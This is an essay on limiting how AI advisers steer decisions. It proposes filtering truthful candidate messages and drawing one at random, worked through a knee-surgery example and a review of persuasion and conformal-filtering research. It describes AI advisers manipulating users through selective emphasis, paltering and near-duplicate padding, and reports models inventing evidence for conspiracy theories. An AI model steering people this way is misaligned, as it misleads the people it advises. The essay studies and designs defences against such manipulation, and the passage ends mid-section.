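# Choosing at random among admissible messages to limit how an AI adviser steers decisions

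## The adviser's choice of message and the proposal to randomize it

Random choice among admissible messages is a proposed safeguard for AI advisers, systems that send a message to a listener who then makes a decision. An adviser can usually answer a question with many different true messages, but the listener sees only one. If the adviser picks that message for its effect on the decision, it can influence the decision greatly without saying anything false, so rules about honesty don't prevent this. Under the safeguard, the system's designers fix a test that every message must pass, and a random number determines which of the passing messages the adviser sends.

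### Many true answers to one question

A patient with a damaged knee who is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy might ask an AI adviser what to consider. The facts might be that most people who have surgery are in less pain a year later, that many who do physiotherapy never need surgery, that surgery carries a small risk of infection, and that physiotherapy means months of exercises, which many people give up. The adviser can open with any of these facts. It can say how many patients in a hundred get an infection or how many don't. It can spend four sentences on the exercises and one on the infection. A fact-checker would pass every version, but patients who read different versions will, on average, choose differently. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) found that language models make similar changes when a prompt names an institution's goal. The models seldom dropped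 facts, but they moved the favourable ones forward and reworded the rest.

The number of facts also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that unconstrained AI persuaders made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Constraining their output cut this to about 12 and reduced their persuasiveness to human levels. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact. Fact-checkable claims can be false, so this result is not specifically about honest advisers. But an adviser with many true facts supporting one side can also use their number to persuade.

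A wary patient can ask for the other side of the case, but the adviser also chooses that answer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical politician who asks an AI for evidence against the AI's claim and gets the weakest counterarguments available. The essay suggests that one can often persuade people without lying, by highlighting some evidence and neglecting the rest, though it offers this as an impression without arguing for it at length.

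The companies that build these systems recognize that an assistant can mislead users without saying anything false. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, lists truthfulness and non-deception as separate properties, and its rule on deception covers deception through technically true statements and selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission.

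Both rules concern what the system is trying to do, which is hard to infer from a message. An adviser with no leaning could have sent any of the knee messages. Banning selective emphasis would not work either, because every message short enough to read leaves something out. Anthropic also allows some emphasis that most people would approve of. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude may point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time. If messages are chosen at random, an outsider needs to check the adviser's procedure instead of its motive, and has at least some hope of doing so.

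### Why an adviser would steer at all

An adviser can push patients towards surgery even if nobody favours it. The general reason, given by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) in *User maximization*, is that an instruction to "maximize X" is an instruction to optimize the user if X includes something the user does.

Yudkowsky's example is a system that chooses its policy by maximizing the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The instructions are a variable inside the formula, so the system can raise the probability either by getting better at the work or by getting the user to ask for something easier. It will choose whichever raises the probability more. If the designers had fixed the instructions outside the formula, only better work would raise it. In the parent entry, *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky extends the point to any goal achieved through steps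 that involve users or programmers, where the system has an incentive to optimize those people too unless someone specifically prevents it.

The same thing can happen to the knee patient even when the adviser's objective looks harmless and doesn't mention physiotherapy. Say a hospital sets its adviser to maximize patients' satisfaction scores three months after the consultation. If surgery patients are still sore at three months and give lower scores, the adviser can raise its average by sending whichever message keeps patients away from surgery, including those who would have been better off two years later if they had had the operation.

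With an adviser, it is awkward to exclude the user's response from the formula. Advice is meant to help decisions go well, so almost any measure of success based on outcomes depends on the user's decision. Designers could score only the text, on qualities such as accuracy and readability, but they would then lose whatever they might have learned from what happened to the patients.

Instructing the system to advise fairly is the simpler remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on models rewarded only for the outcome of their persuasion. They learned shortcuts that worked on the listener but that the study classes as misaligned. The researchers then tried prompting the models with acceptable strategies and training them on demonstrations filtered to exclude every conversation containing a misaligned strategy.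 Neither fix lasted while the reward stayed the same. The study covers fabricated claims as well as other tactics, so it does not cleanly test an adviser confined to the truth. It does suggest that an instruction to advise fairly will not last long when the system is rewarded for the listener's decision.

### Generate, filter, draw, send

The remaining option is to make the adviser maximize less strongly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists eight research problems. One is "mild optimization", the design of systems that pursue a goal without trying too hard. Another is removing default incentives to manipulate the people in charge. Choosing messages at random applies a tool from mild optimization to the problem of manipulation. The procedure has four steps.

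1. Generate. The adviser writes a number of candidate messages that answer the listener's question.
2. Filter. A test discards the candidates that fail it. The messages that pass a stated test, such as being true, relevant and complete enough, form the admissible set.
3. Draw. A random number selects one message from the admissible set, using probabilities that the designers fixed beforehand. In the simplest version every message has the same probability.
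4. Send. The listener receives that message, unaltered.

Each step can reintroduce steering. A generator that has learned from outcomes may produce candidates that all lean the same way, so even a fair draw among them would lean that way too. A filter that considers how listeners are likely to react is still optimizing for their reactions. And if the system can reject a draw, it can keep drawing until it gets the message it would have chosen without randomization.

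The random draw comes from quantilization, an alternative to maximizing that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a paper on "quantilizers". *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of that work, explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution over possible actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top slice. Bizarre actions that score very well are rare in a distribution of ordinary human behaviour, so the draw seldom lands on one, whereas a maximizer would choose it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, while a picker that searches as hard as possible for some extreme quality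 may end up with the rotten one.

An equal-probability draw from the whole admissible set makes no use of the ranking. Drawing from a narrower top slice gives the score more influence. The designers then get higher-scoring messages, but also more steering if the score depends on what the listener decides.

### The patient and twenty messages

Suppose the filter leaves the knee adviser with 20 truthful messages. If the patient reads the one least favourable to surgery, their chance of choosing surgery is 0.31, meaning that 31 in 100 such patients would choose it. The next message gives a chance of 0.33, the one after that 0.35, and so on up to 0.69 for the most favourable.

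Whether 0.69 is too high depends on the reference point, which is how often listeners would choose an option after a full and balanced account. Here it is 0.50 for surgery. The full account may run to many pages, which is one reason the adviser sends something shorter. Steering is the shift a message causes in the listener's decision away from the reference point. The message at 0.69 steers by 0.19 towards surgery, and the one at 0.31 steers by 0.19 towards physiotherapy.

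| How the adviser chooses | Chance of surgery | Steering | Expected operations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the message most favourable to surgery | 0.69 | +0.19 | 690 |
| Picks the message most favourable to physiotherapy | 0.31 | −0.19 | 310 |
| Draws one of the 20 with equal probability | 0.50 on average | 0 on average | 500 |

An adviser rewarded for surgery thus causes 190 extra operations per 1,000 patients, all following truthful advice. Choosing uniformly at random among the admissible messages prevents these extra operations.

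The draw does so only on average. None of the 20 messages is exactly at 0.50, so every patient receives a text that pushes a little one way or the other. The typical push under the draw is 0.10, against 0.19 for an adviser that always picks an extreme, and one patient in 20 still gets the message that the surgery-seeking adviser would have sent. Picking from the heap of apples is safe because bad apples are rare, whereas here every message tilts slightly and the protection comes from tilts that cancel across patients. Someone who cares only about the single patient in front of them may reasonably find that unsatisfying, since the draw stops the adviser from choosing the direction of the push but the message still affects the patient.

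Sending the message at 0.49 or 0.51 would be better than drawing one at random if someone trustworthy knew all 20 numbers and the reference point. In practice the numbers would usually be predictions, quite possibly the adviser's own, and a system that can benefit from choosing the message can also benefit from slanting the predictions. A random draw requires only that the set as a whole be balanced, with no forecast for any individual message. That leaves less to check, though the balance still has to be checked.

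Whether the proposal works therefore depends on how the designers define the admissible set, how much steering remains possible within it, and how much the random draw lowers answer quality.

Much depends on how admissibility is defined, because nothing in the four steps guarantees that the messages will lie evenly on both sides of the reference point, as they do in the example. MIRI says that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. For an adviser, the distribution has to come partly from the test for admissibility. A test for truth alone would admit a message that mentions only the risk of infection. A demanding test for completeness might leave only two or three nearly identical messages, so choosing among them at random would make little difference.

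Steering can survive randomization if the set of admissible messages is itself skewed. Suppose the test for completeness requires a detailed account of the operation, and this excludes the five messages most favourable to physiotherapy. The remaining fifteen have probabilities of the patient choosing the operation that range from 0.41 to 0.69. A fair draw among them gives an average of 0.55, or 50 extra operations per 1,000 patients, and an auditor who inspected only the random number generator would find nothing wrong. Somebody also has to compare the set's average with an estimate of how patients would choose after a full and balanced account, and producing that estimate is a research task in its own right.

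Choosing the message at random lowers its quality on average. The 20 messages are all true, but they will not be equally clear or equally well suited to a patient who has, say, a job that rules out three months of exercises. An adviser free to choose could send the best one, while a uniform draw gives every message the same chance, however unclear it is. A patient who misunderstands an unclear message may end up further from the choice they would have made with full information than one who got a clear message that leans slightly toward one option.

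## Deciding which messages are admissible

Designers can choose from four tests for the filter, in order of increasing strictness: every claim in the message is true; the message omits no material fact; the overall impression is accurate; a reviewer approves the message. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, separates fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", its name for technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. The first three tests address these in turn. A reviewer can also object to problems that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

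### Every claim is true

Fact-checkers can apply this test one sentence at a time, and software can do most of the checking. Typically, one model splits the message into separate claims and another looks up and scores each one. This is the easiest of the four tests to audit because two checkers can compare their verdicts on the same sentence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive a language model remains under a rule of this kind. American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. When the researchers allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent evidence (814 participants), conversations in favour of the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. In a further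 study (818 participants), they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the rise shrank to 4.55 points. Conversations against the theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points compared with 12.9.

The drop from 11.9 to 4.55 overstates how much truthfulness weakened the arguments. Under the stricter prompt, the model argued for the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations where it was told to. In the rest it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. About two-fifths of the drop therefore came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. These shares are approximate, since the researchers did not preregister the truth-only study and recruited its participants separately. The 64%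 is the more useful number for a designer, because a hospital that has trained its adviser to favour surgery can't count on the adviser arguing against it.

False claims do not explain the remaining effect. About 6% of the model's supporting claims were still false, but in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 5.1 points, slightly more than in the study as a whole. Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, whether each claim is true, from global truth, whether the conclusion the claims are meant to support is true. A model can meet the local standard and miss the global one by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something false.

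Conspiracy theories are also unusually hard to support with facts. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false. A choice between surgery and physiotherapy has good facts on both sides, so a truth test probably removes less steering there. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues studied this more ordinary kind of material in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (2025). They used language models to write positive and negative articles that relied on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications, and randomly assigned readers to them. The lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of selected factual statements from mainstream media. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly reports that, in conversations about politics, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make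 it significantly more persuasive.

The order of true claims can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of altered summaries of books and television episodes, in which each claim is correct but the overall account is wrong. A checker that examines one claim at a time would find no errors in them. The knee adviser could mislead in the same way by saying "many patients stopped their exercises" and then "many patients later had surgery". Both sentences are true, but placing them together suggests that the same patients did both.

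Most of the claims that the truth test wrongly excludes are true but impossible to confirm. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, labelled model-written answers by hand and counted unverifiable claims as failures along with false ones. A hospital that did the same would lose a sentence such as "patients here who give up the exercises usually do so in the second month" if the physiotherapists knew it from experience but had never published it. Otherwise the rule seems to put an honest adviser at little disadvantage. *Truth Wins*, which reports four experiments with human participants and language models, found that messages written to be true persuaded more than messages written to be false.

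### No material fact is missing

To test for omissions, someone first has to list the facts that a message must contain. In the JANUS benchmark of Giannouris and colleagues, for example, each of the 160 scenarios has six facts, three for a decision and three against. A language model drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960. They kept a fact only if it could plausibly affect the decision, was realistic, clearly counted for or against the option given that person's circumstances, and added something the other five did not. Two of the researchers separately rated the facts in 40 scenarios and agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Surgeons and physiotherapists drawing up a list for real patients would have more to disagree about, because the JANUS scenarios were invented and their facts were stipulated to be true.

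Once the list exists, a model can check each message against it. That check would have caught little of the distortion in JANUS. When the researchers gave models an institution's goal, the largest shift in which facts appeared was equivalent to losing about one unfavourable fact in every eleven summaries, and for most models the shift was much smaller. The share of fact pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by between 4 and 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Wording shifted most. A judge scored each statement of a fact as +1 if the phrasing favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against it and 0 if it was neutral, and the average score rose by between 0.15 and 0.30 for every model. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900", which still includes the fact and gives the right number.

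A completeness test also excludes good short answers. A patient who has already tried six months of physiotherapy doesn't need to hear that it takes months, but a fixed list would reject any message that left this out. Each fact added to the list makes the shortest admissible message longer, and at some length patients stop reading and miss the facts at the end. The list can also be biased. If it required six facts about the risks of surgery and two about the drawbacks of physiotherapy, messages that were complete by the hospital's standard would still be tilted against surgery.

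### The overall impression is accurate

The hospital can test the impression each message gives directly, by showing it to a sample of people, asking how many patients in a hundred they think get an infection or how many who start with physiotherapy later have surgery, and comparing their answers with the true figures. The questions should be about facts rather than which treatment the reader would choose, because filtering messages by readers' choices would itself steer decisions.

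Comparing the text with a neutral version takes less work. JANUS does this on five measures: which facts appear, how much of the text goes to each side, which side comes first, how many of the original numbers remain, and whether the wording favours one option. A designer could reject any candidate that differs too much from the neutral version on any measure. This depends on the neutral version being neutral. JANUS uses what the same model writes without an institutional goal, so the comparison would miss any leaning the model always has.

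Neither method tests whether the message leads to the right conclusion, and for the knee patient neither could. Global truth is a workable standard for a claim such as "the moon landing was faked", where a checker can look up the answer, but not for whether this patient should have surgery. A checker can still verify whether the patient's beliefs about risks and benefits are accurate, but even when they are, a message can make one of them feel more important than the others.

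Trained raters do not identify misleading messages very reliably. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models tried to talk others into wrong answers. Judges labelled the tactics in each conversation and agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. Agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance, and it was low for both human judges and language models. Yet misleading statements and flattery were the only tactics that predicted successful persuasion once the analysis accounted for the others. The persuaders were free to lie, and false statements appeared in about half of the conversations. Only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about advisers that make only true statements.

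If judges disagree this much, the voting rule largely determines which messages pass. Rejecting a message on a single objection would discard many fair ones, while requiring a majority to object would admit many unfair ones. The test can also exclude a message because of what its readers already believed. People who think infections after knee surgery are common may still overestimate the rate after reading an accurate sentence about it, and the designers would then exclude the sentence for an error it didn't cause.

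### A reviewer approves the message

A reviewer's approval is the strictest test if the reviewer checks everything above and also asks whether they would be willing to give the message to a patient themselves. A good reviewer will notice a frightening tone or a false sense of urgency that no rule mentions. In a hospital, the obvious choices for reviewer are a clinician, a panel that includes former patients, or another AI model.

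Listeners make poor reviewers. In Costello and colleagues' first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants rated the AI after talking with it. Those who heard it promote a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than did those who heard it argue against one, and the two groups' ratings of its bias did not differ significantly. A hospital that approved messages based on patient satisfaction would learn very little about whether those messages steer patients' decisions.

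AI reviewers are fast enough to read twenty messages per patient, but true statements can mislead them too. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, each with a hint that was true but did not answer the question. One question asked which country a writer's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint described his second wife, who was German. Hints like this reduced the models' accuracy by 25% on average. These were older models and the task was trivia, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The weakness still matters for a reviewer, because the looser tests admit messages that are true but misleading.

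Human reviewers are slow, so they would probably approve templates in advance, and the adviser would lose some of its ability to fit an answer to the patient. Reviewers also reject messages for bad reasons. A surgeon who mostly sees people for whom physiotherapy failed may strike out an accurate sentence about patients who did well without an operation, because it doesn't match the patients the surgeon sees. Errors like this all bias the selection of messages in the same direction, and unlike a mistake in a fact-check, they leave no false sentence for an outsider to find.

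### Error guarantees from conformal methods

None of these tests is perfect, so a designer would like to know how often bad messages get through. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses a sample of labelled cases to set a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate, whatever model produced the output.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to factual accuracy. Their system splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a reliability score, deletes those that score below a threshold and joins the rest. The score that worked best came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. To set the threshold, people label the claims in answers to a sample of questions as true or false. For each question, the designers find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claims. With 50 labelled questions and a tolerated error rate of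 20%, they sort the 50 thresholds and take the 41st lowest. If a new question is of the same kind as the 50, its own threshold is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the chance that the 41st is high enough is at least 41 in 51, or just over 80%.

On short biographies written by GPT-4, this raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half the claims. The 80% is an average over questions, so an adviser could reach it while doing very well on questions about knees and badly on questions about rare conditions. Two later papers address this. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that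 varies with features of the input.

A harder problem for an adviser is that the method removes doubtful claims, but its guarantee doesn't require it to remove them evenly. If the research on physiotherapy is thinner than the research on surgery, claims in favour of physiotherapy will tend to score lower, and the filter will delete more of them. Filtering could then make the message less balanced even as it makes the remaining claims more reliable. Extending the guarantee to cover omissions is not straightforward either. The 2024 extension can handle harms other than falsehood, such as toxic content, but it assumes that saying nothing does no harm, which fails for omissions because an empty message omits everything.

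In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that empty messages are a practical problem too. The usual accuracy measure counts an empty answer as correct, and filters set for high accuracy often left little or no content. They therefore recommend also measuring how many answers still have content after filtering and whether that content is enough to answer the question. They also found that the guarantee fails when the labelled sample doesn't match the answers in use. Accuracy could fall below the target when they set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, and it fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. The answers of an adviser that keeps learning from outcomes will also stop matching its labelled sample, so the hospital would have to label new answers after every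 update. For the filter itself, small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim did as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The guarantee so far covers a single answer, but a random draw needs a set of answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build such a set by sampling one answer at a time. Their system rejects an answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it closely resembles one already in the set, and it stops sampling when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. They use labelled examples to set all three cut-offs so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability.

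That suits a user who will look through the set and pick. For a random draw it is the wrong guarantee, because one good answer among ten satisfies it and the draw will usually miss that one. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, ran the procedure on trivia questions and found that for nearly 30% of them, fewer than a fifth of the answers in the set were acceptable. Asked for the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the system returned a set of four: the correct "chicken ranch" and three variants of "Miss Mona's". An equal-probability draw would be wrong three times in four. (The three variants also show how near-duplicates can distort a draw, which is a matter for the probabilities.)

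Gui and colleagues offer a guarantee much better suited to a random draw. They train a predictor of whether an output is acceptable, use labelled examples to set a cut-off, and certify the outputs that score above it. On average, the share of certified outputs that are unacceptable stays below a chosen limit. If that limit is 5% and the draw picks uniformly among certified messages, the listener gets an unacceptable message at most 5% of the time. About 500 labelled examples were enough in their tests. When they relied on the model's own stated confidence instead, they missed the target at every level they tried on one of their datasets, so an adviser should not certify its own messages. Their proof covers outputs that answer different prompts. Twenty answers to one patient's question are much more alike, so a designer would have to show that the guarantee still holds for them.

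In all of these methods, whoever labels the examples decides what counts as "acceptable". For news summaries, Quach and colleagues counted a summary as acceptable if it shared enough wording with one written by a person. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto's method scores each claim independently, so it controls the truth of each claim on its own. A hospital could label messages by the impression they leave and calibrate on that, but any disagreement among the judges would then carry over into the guarantee. The guarantees also cover only how many bad messages are admitted, not which good ones are excluded, though this matters just as much for steering.

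### How a tilted set steers

A truth filter can bias the set of admissible messages as easily as a completeness test can. Suppose the filter rejects the eight of the knee adviser's 20 messages that are least favourable to surgery, because they cite small, recent physiotherapy studies that score as unreliable. The remaining twelve range from 0.47 to 0.69, so a uniform draw among them averages 0.58 instead of 0.50, or 80 extra operations per 1,000 patients.

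That is still fewer than the 190 that an adviser free to pick would cause. Measurement is needed to separate the steering due to the set from the steering due to selection. In this example, each message removed from the bottom of the list adds another 0.01 to the average.

The damage comes from errors that depend on which option a message favours. If the filter had discarded eight messages at random, the average would typically have moved by only about 0.02, in either direction. An auditor can look for such errors without knowing any of the probabilities, by comparing how many surgery-leaning and physiotherapy-leaning candidates pass. Here all ten of the surgery-leaning messages pass, but only two of the ten physiotherapy-leaning ones do. A gap that large needs an explanation, even if each rejection looks reasonable by itself. The hospital has to keep the rejected messages so that an auditor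 can make this comparison.

### Who draws the boundary, and how narrowly

If nobody else sets the boundary, the company that built the model does. In their last study, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in 21% of conversations, and 4% of its supporting claims were false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97%, and 41% of its claims were false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time. A hospital that relies on a model's built-in limits would adopt one of these very different standards, and might adopt another when it changes supplier.

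The hospital knows the patients and the evidence, but it may earn money from operations or want to shorten its waiting list. A panel of surgeons, physiotherapists and former patients would have opposing interests, which gives some protection, but not against beliefs they all share. Whoever writes the test for admissibility should settle it before seeing how the candidate messages affect patients' choices. Otherwise they can adjust its wording until the admissible messages produce the result they want, and this will be hard to spot because the final version will look like any other quality standard.

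The designers also have to decide how many messages to let through. A narrow set protects against an adviser that finds a way around the draw, because even its most slanted message is mild. It also gives more power to whoever sets the boundary. The knee example shows both effects:

| Messages in the set | Most favourable to surgery, if the set is centred on 0.50 | Average draw, if the boundary favours surgery as much as possible |
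|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

With all 20 messages in the set, the boundary can't be biased, but an adviser that cheats on the draw can reach 0.69. With only two, the adviser can do almost nothing, but a biased panel can move the average draw to 0.68, nearly as far as an unrestricted adviser can. A properly centred narrow set is also better for the patient, because the typical push from a single message falls from 0.10 with 20 messages to 0.02 with four.

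How narrow the admissible set should be therefore depends on whether the hospital has more reason to distrust the adviser or the people who write the test. It also depends on the kind of test. An outsider can check the results of a fact-check or a comparison with a published list by repeating it, so narrowing the set in those ways is fairly safe. Reviewers' judgments are much harder to repeat. If reviewers cut the set from twelve messages to four, the hospital should at least have a second panel, with different interests, review the same twelve without seeing the first panel's decisions.

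## Setting the probability of each message

Designers who want to give every message the same chance first have to decide what counts as one message. An adviser can word the same point in many ways, so a random draw from a list of texts favours whichever point appears on the list most often.

### Near-copies in the list

Suppose the message most favourable to surgery, at 0.69, passes the filter in ten wordings, while each of the knee adviser's other 19 messages passes in one. A uniform draw over the resulting 29 texts sends the 0.69 message to about 34 patients in 100 instead of 5. The other 19 probabilities add up to 9.31, so the average chance of surgery rises from 0.50 to (9.31 + 10 × 0.69) / 29, or about 0.56. This adds 59 operations per 1,000 patients, even though every text is true and the random number generator works perfectly. With a hundred wordings, the average would reach 0.66.

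Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, illustrate the trick with the film *The Matrix*, whose hero must choose between a blue pill and a red one. In their version, the man offering the pills keeps adding new ones in slightly different shades, and each extra shade of blue makes a random pick more likely to be bluish. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, apply the same idea to news feeds. If a feed shows posts uniformly at random, someone who adds *k* near-copies to *n* existing posts gets a *k*/(*n* + *k*) share of the feed, which approaches 1 as *k* grows.

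An adviser rewarded for surgery could pad the list like this on purpose. Padding can also happen by accident, because a language model asked for many candidate messages will often repeat its most common points in new words.

### Drawing a meaning first

The usual fix is to group texts that mean the same thing, pick a group at random with each equally likely, and then pick one of its texts the same way. A text's probability is then 1 divided by the product of the number of groups and the number of texts in its group. Each of the ten wordings gets 1 in 200, every other message gets 1 in 20, and the average returns to 0.50.

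*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to form the groups. The method samples several answers and groups two of them together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. An adviser needs only this grouping step, but the method also calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups, called "semantic entropy", to detect answers that are wrong and that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

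But how to group the answers is a choice. When asked for the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service, one model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact day, and the method treated these as different meanings. Whether they are different depends on why the reader is asking, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such cases take context and judgement. They also find equivalence harder to apply to long passages, which may agree on some claims but not others, and most medical advice consists of such passages.

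Standard software can wrongly merge messages or wrongly separate them. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A tool that measures general similarity scored contradictory answers, such as "the capital is Paris" and "the capital is Madrid", at 0.91 out of 1 on average. Entailment models scored pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length at only 0.29 on average. The similarity tool could therefore group a message for surgery with one against it, and the entailment models could split ten wordings of one message into several groups.

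Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that also takes the question as input, and it improved the detection of unreliable answers in 120 of 126 tests. They trained it on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for questions about capital cities, but the knee adviser's 20 messages are all correct, so a tool trained this way might put them all in one group.

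The following table shows what such errors do to the knee example, with the 0.69 message in ten wordings throughout.

| What the draw treats as one message | Items in the draw | Average chance of surgery | Extra operations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text | 29 | 0.56 | 59 |
| Each meaning, grouped correctly | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each group, with the ten wordings split into four groups | 23 | 0.52 | 25 |
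| Each group, with the six messages most favourable to physiotherapy merged into one | 15 | 0.55 | 47 |

The last row is the most worrying because the merger would be easy to defend. All six messages might contain some version of the claim that exercises usually help, and a reviewer could sincerely call that a single point. Merging the six messages at the other end of the list would prevent 47 operations instead.

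Designers also need a rule for turning pairwise judgments into groups, because a language model may judge that A matches B and B matches C, but that A doesn't match C. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) groups all texts connected by any chain of matches. If each knee message matched its neighbour on the list, that rule would put the message at 0.31 in the same group as the one at 0.69. Designers can at least score the automatic groupings against a person's, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) did.

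Near-copies and different messages differ only by degree, so Berriaud and colleagues average over a range of distance cut-offs instead of choosing one. At each cut-off, their method links all texts closer together than that distance, treats texts with exactly the same links as one group, and gives each group an equal share of the probability. Averaging the results caps the total probability of a cluster of near-copies at a level that depends on how far apart the copies are, not on how many there are. The method leaves the measure of distance to the designer, and Berriaud and colleagues ask that people choose it openly and by agreement.

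Even a perfect grouping by meaning doesn't prevent steering through framing. "Five patients in a hundred get an infection" and "95 patients in a hundred don't" entail each other, so they belong in the same group, yet the second is more reassuring. If nine of the group's ten texts use the reassuring version, the draw within the group will favour surgery. The designers could choose the framing in a separate random draw, or write one text that gives both numbers.

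### Three base distributions

The base distribution is the set of probabilities that the messages have before anyone ranks them. A uniform distribution over meanings is the easiest to state and, once the messages are grouped by meaning, the easiest to audit. It doesn't weight meanings by importance, so a rare complication reaches as many patients as the main benefit. It also gives an advantage to options with many separate points in their favour. If surgery had one decisive advantage and physiotherapy had nine small ones, nine patients in ten would read a message for physiotherapy.

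The designers could instead let a language model write an answer and send it if it passes the filter. Near-copies then do no harm, because the probability of a meaning is the total probability of all its wordings. But current models vary their answers very little. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer survey questions while playing people of various backgrounds. They repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, and the answer never changed for 57% of them. If the knee adviser wrote the 0.61 message 80% of the time and spread the rest evenly, the average would be 0.59, or 87 extra operations per 1,000 patients.

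Much of this sameness comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 models, Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution they asked for and the one they got, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The distance was 0.236 for the raw model and grew at every later training stage, reaching 0.442. A designer could get more variety by generating candidates with the raw model, but would probably have to discard more bad ones.

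A model of what human experts would say is closest to the distribution of human actions in MIRI's original proposal. Experts mention important things more often than trivial ones, and their usual advice has had at least some testing in practice. The designers still have to decide which experts to model. If surgeons' messages average 0.60 and physiotherapists' messages average 0.40, a model trained on three surgeons for every physiotherapist gives 0.55. The model also has to represent a population, because a perfect model of one surgeon would predict nearly the same message every time, leaving little to draw from.

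The experiment with survey questions suggests how to get such a distribution from a language model. When Jang and colleagues simulated 100 people and pooled their answers, the result was 0.46 away from real American survey data on the same scale. When they asked the model once for the percentages, the distance fell to 0.22. The task was multiple-choice questions about public opinion, which is very different from free-text medical advice. Still, it would make sense to ask the model how often experts would make each point and have another program make the random draw.

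Of the three, I expect the expert distribution to produce the best messages and the uniform distribution to leave the least room for argument about the probabilities.

 A hospital whose surgeons and physiotherapists can't agree on a mix may have to settle for the uniform one.

### What ranking adds to a good generator

Adam Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing (sampling only from the top-ranked fraction *q* of the base distribution) adds little to a well-trained generator. Nobody can write down a trusted distribution of human actions, so the natural substitute is a generative model trained on human text and prompted to describe what a good person would do. A single sample from it is roughly as safe as a random good person, and no more capable.

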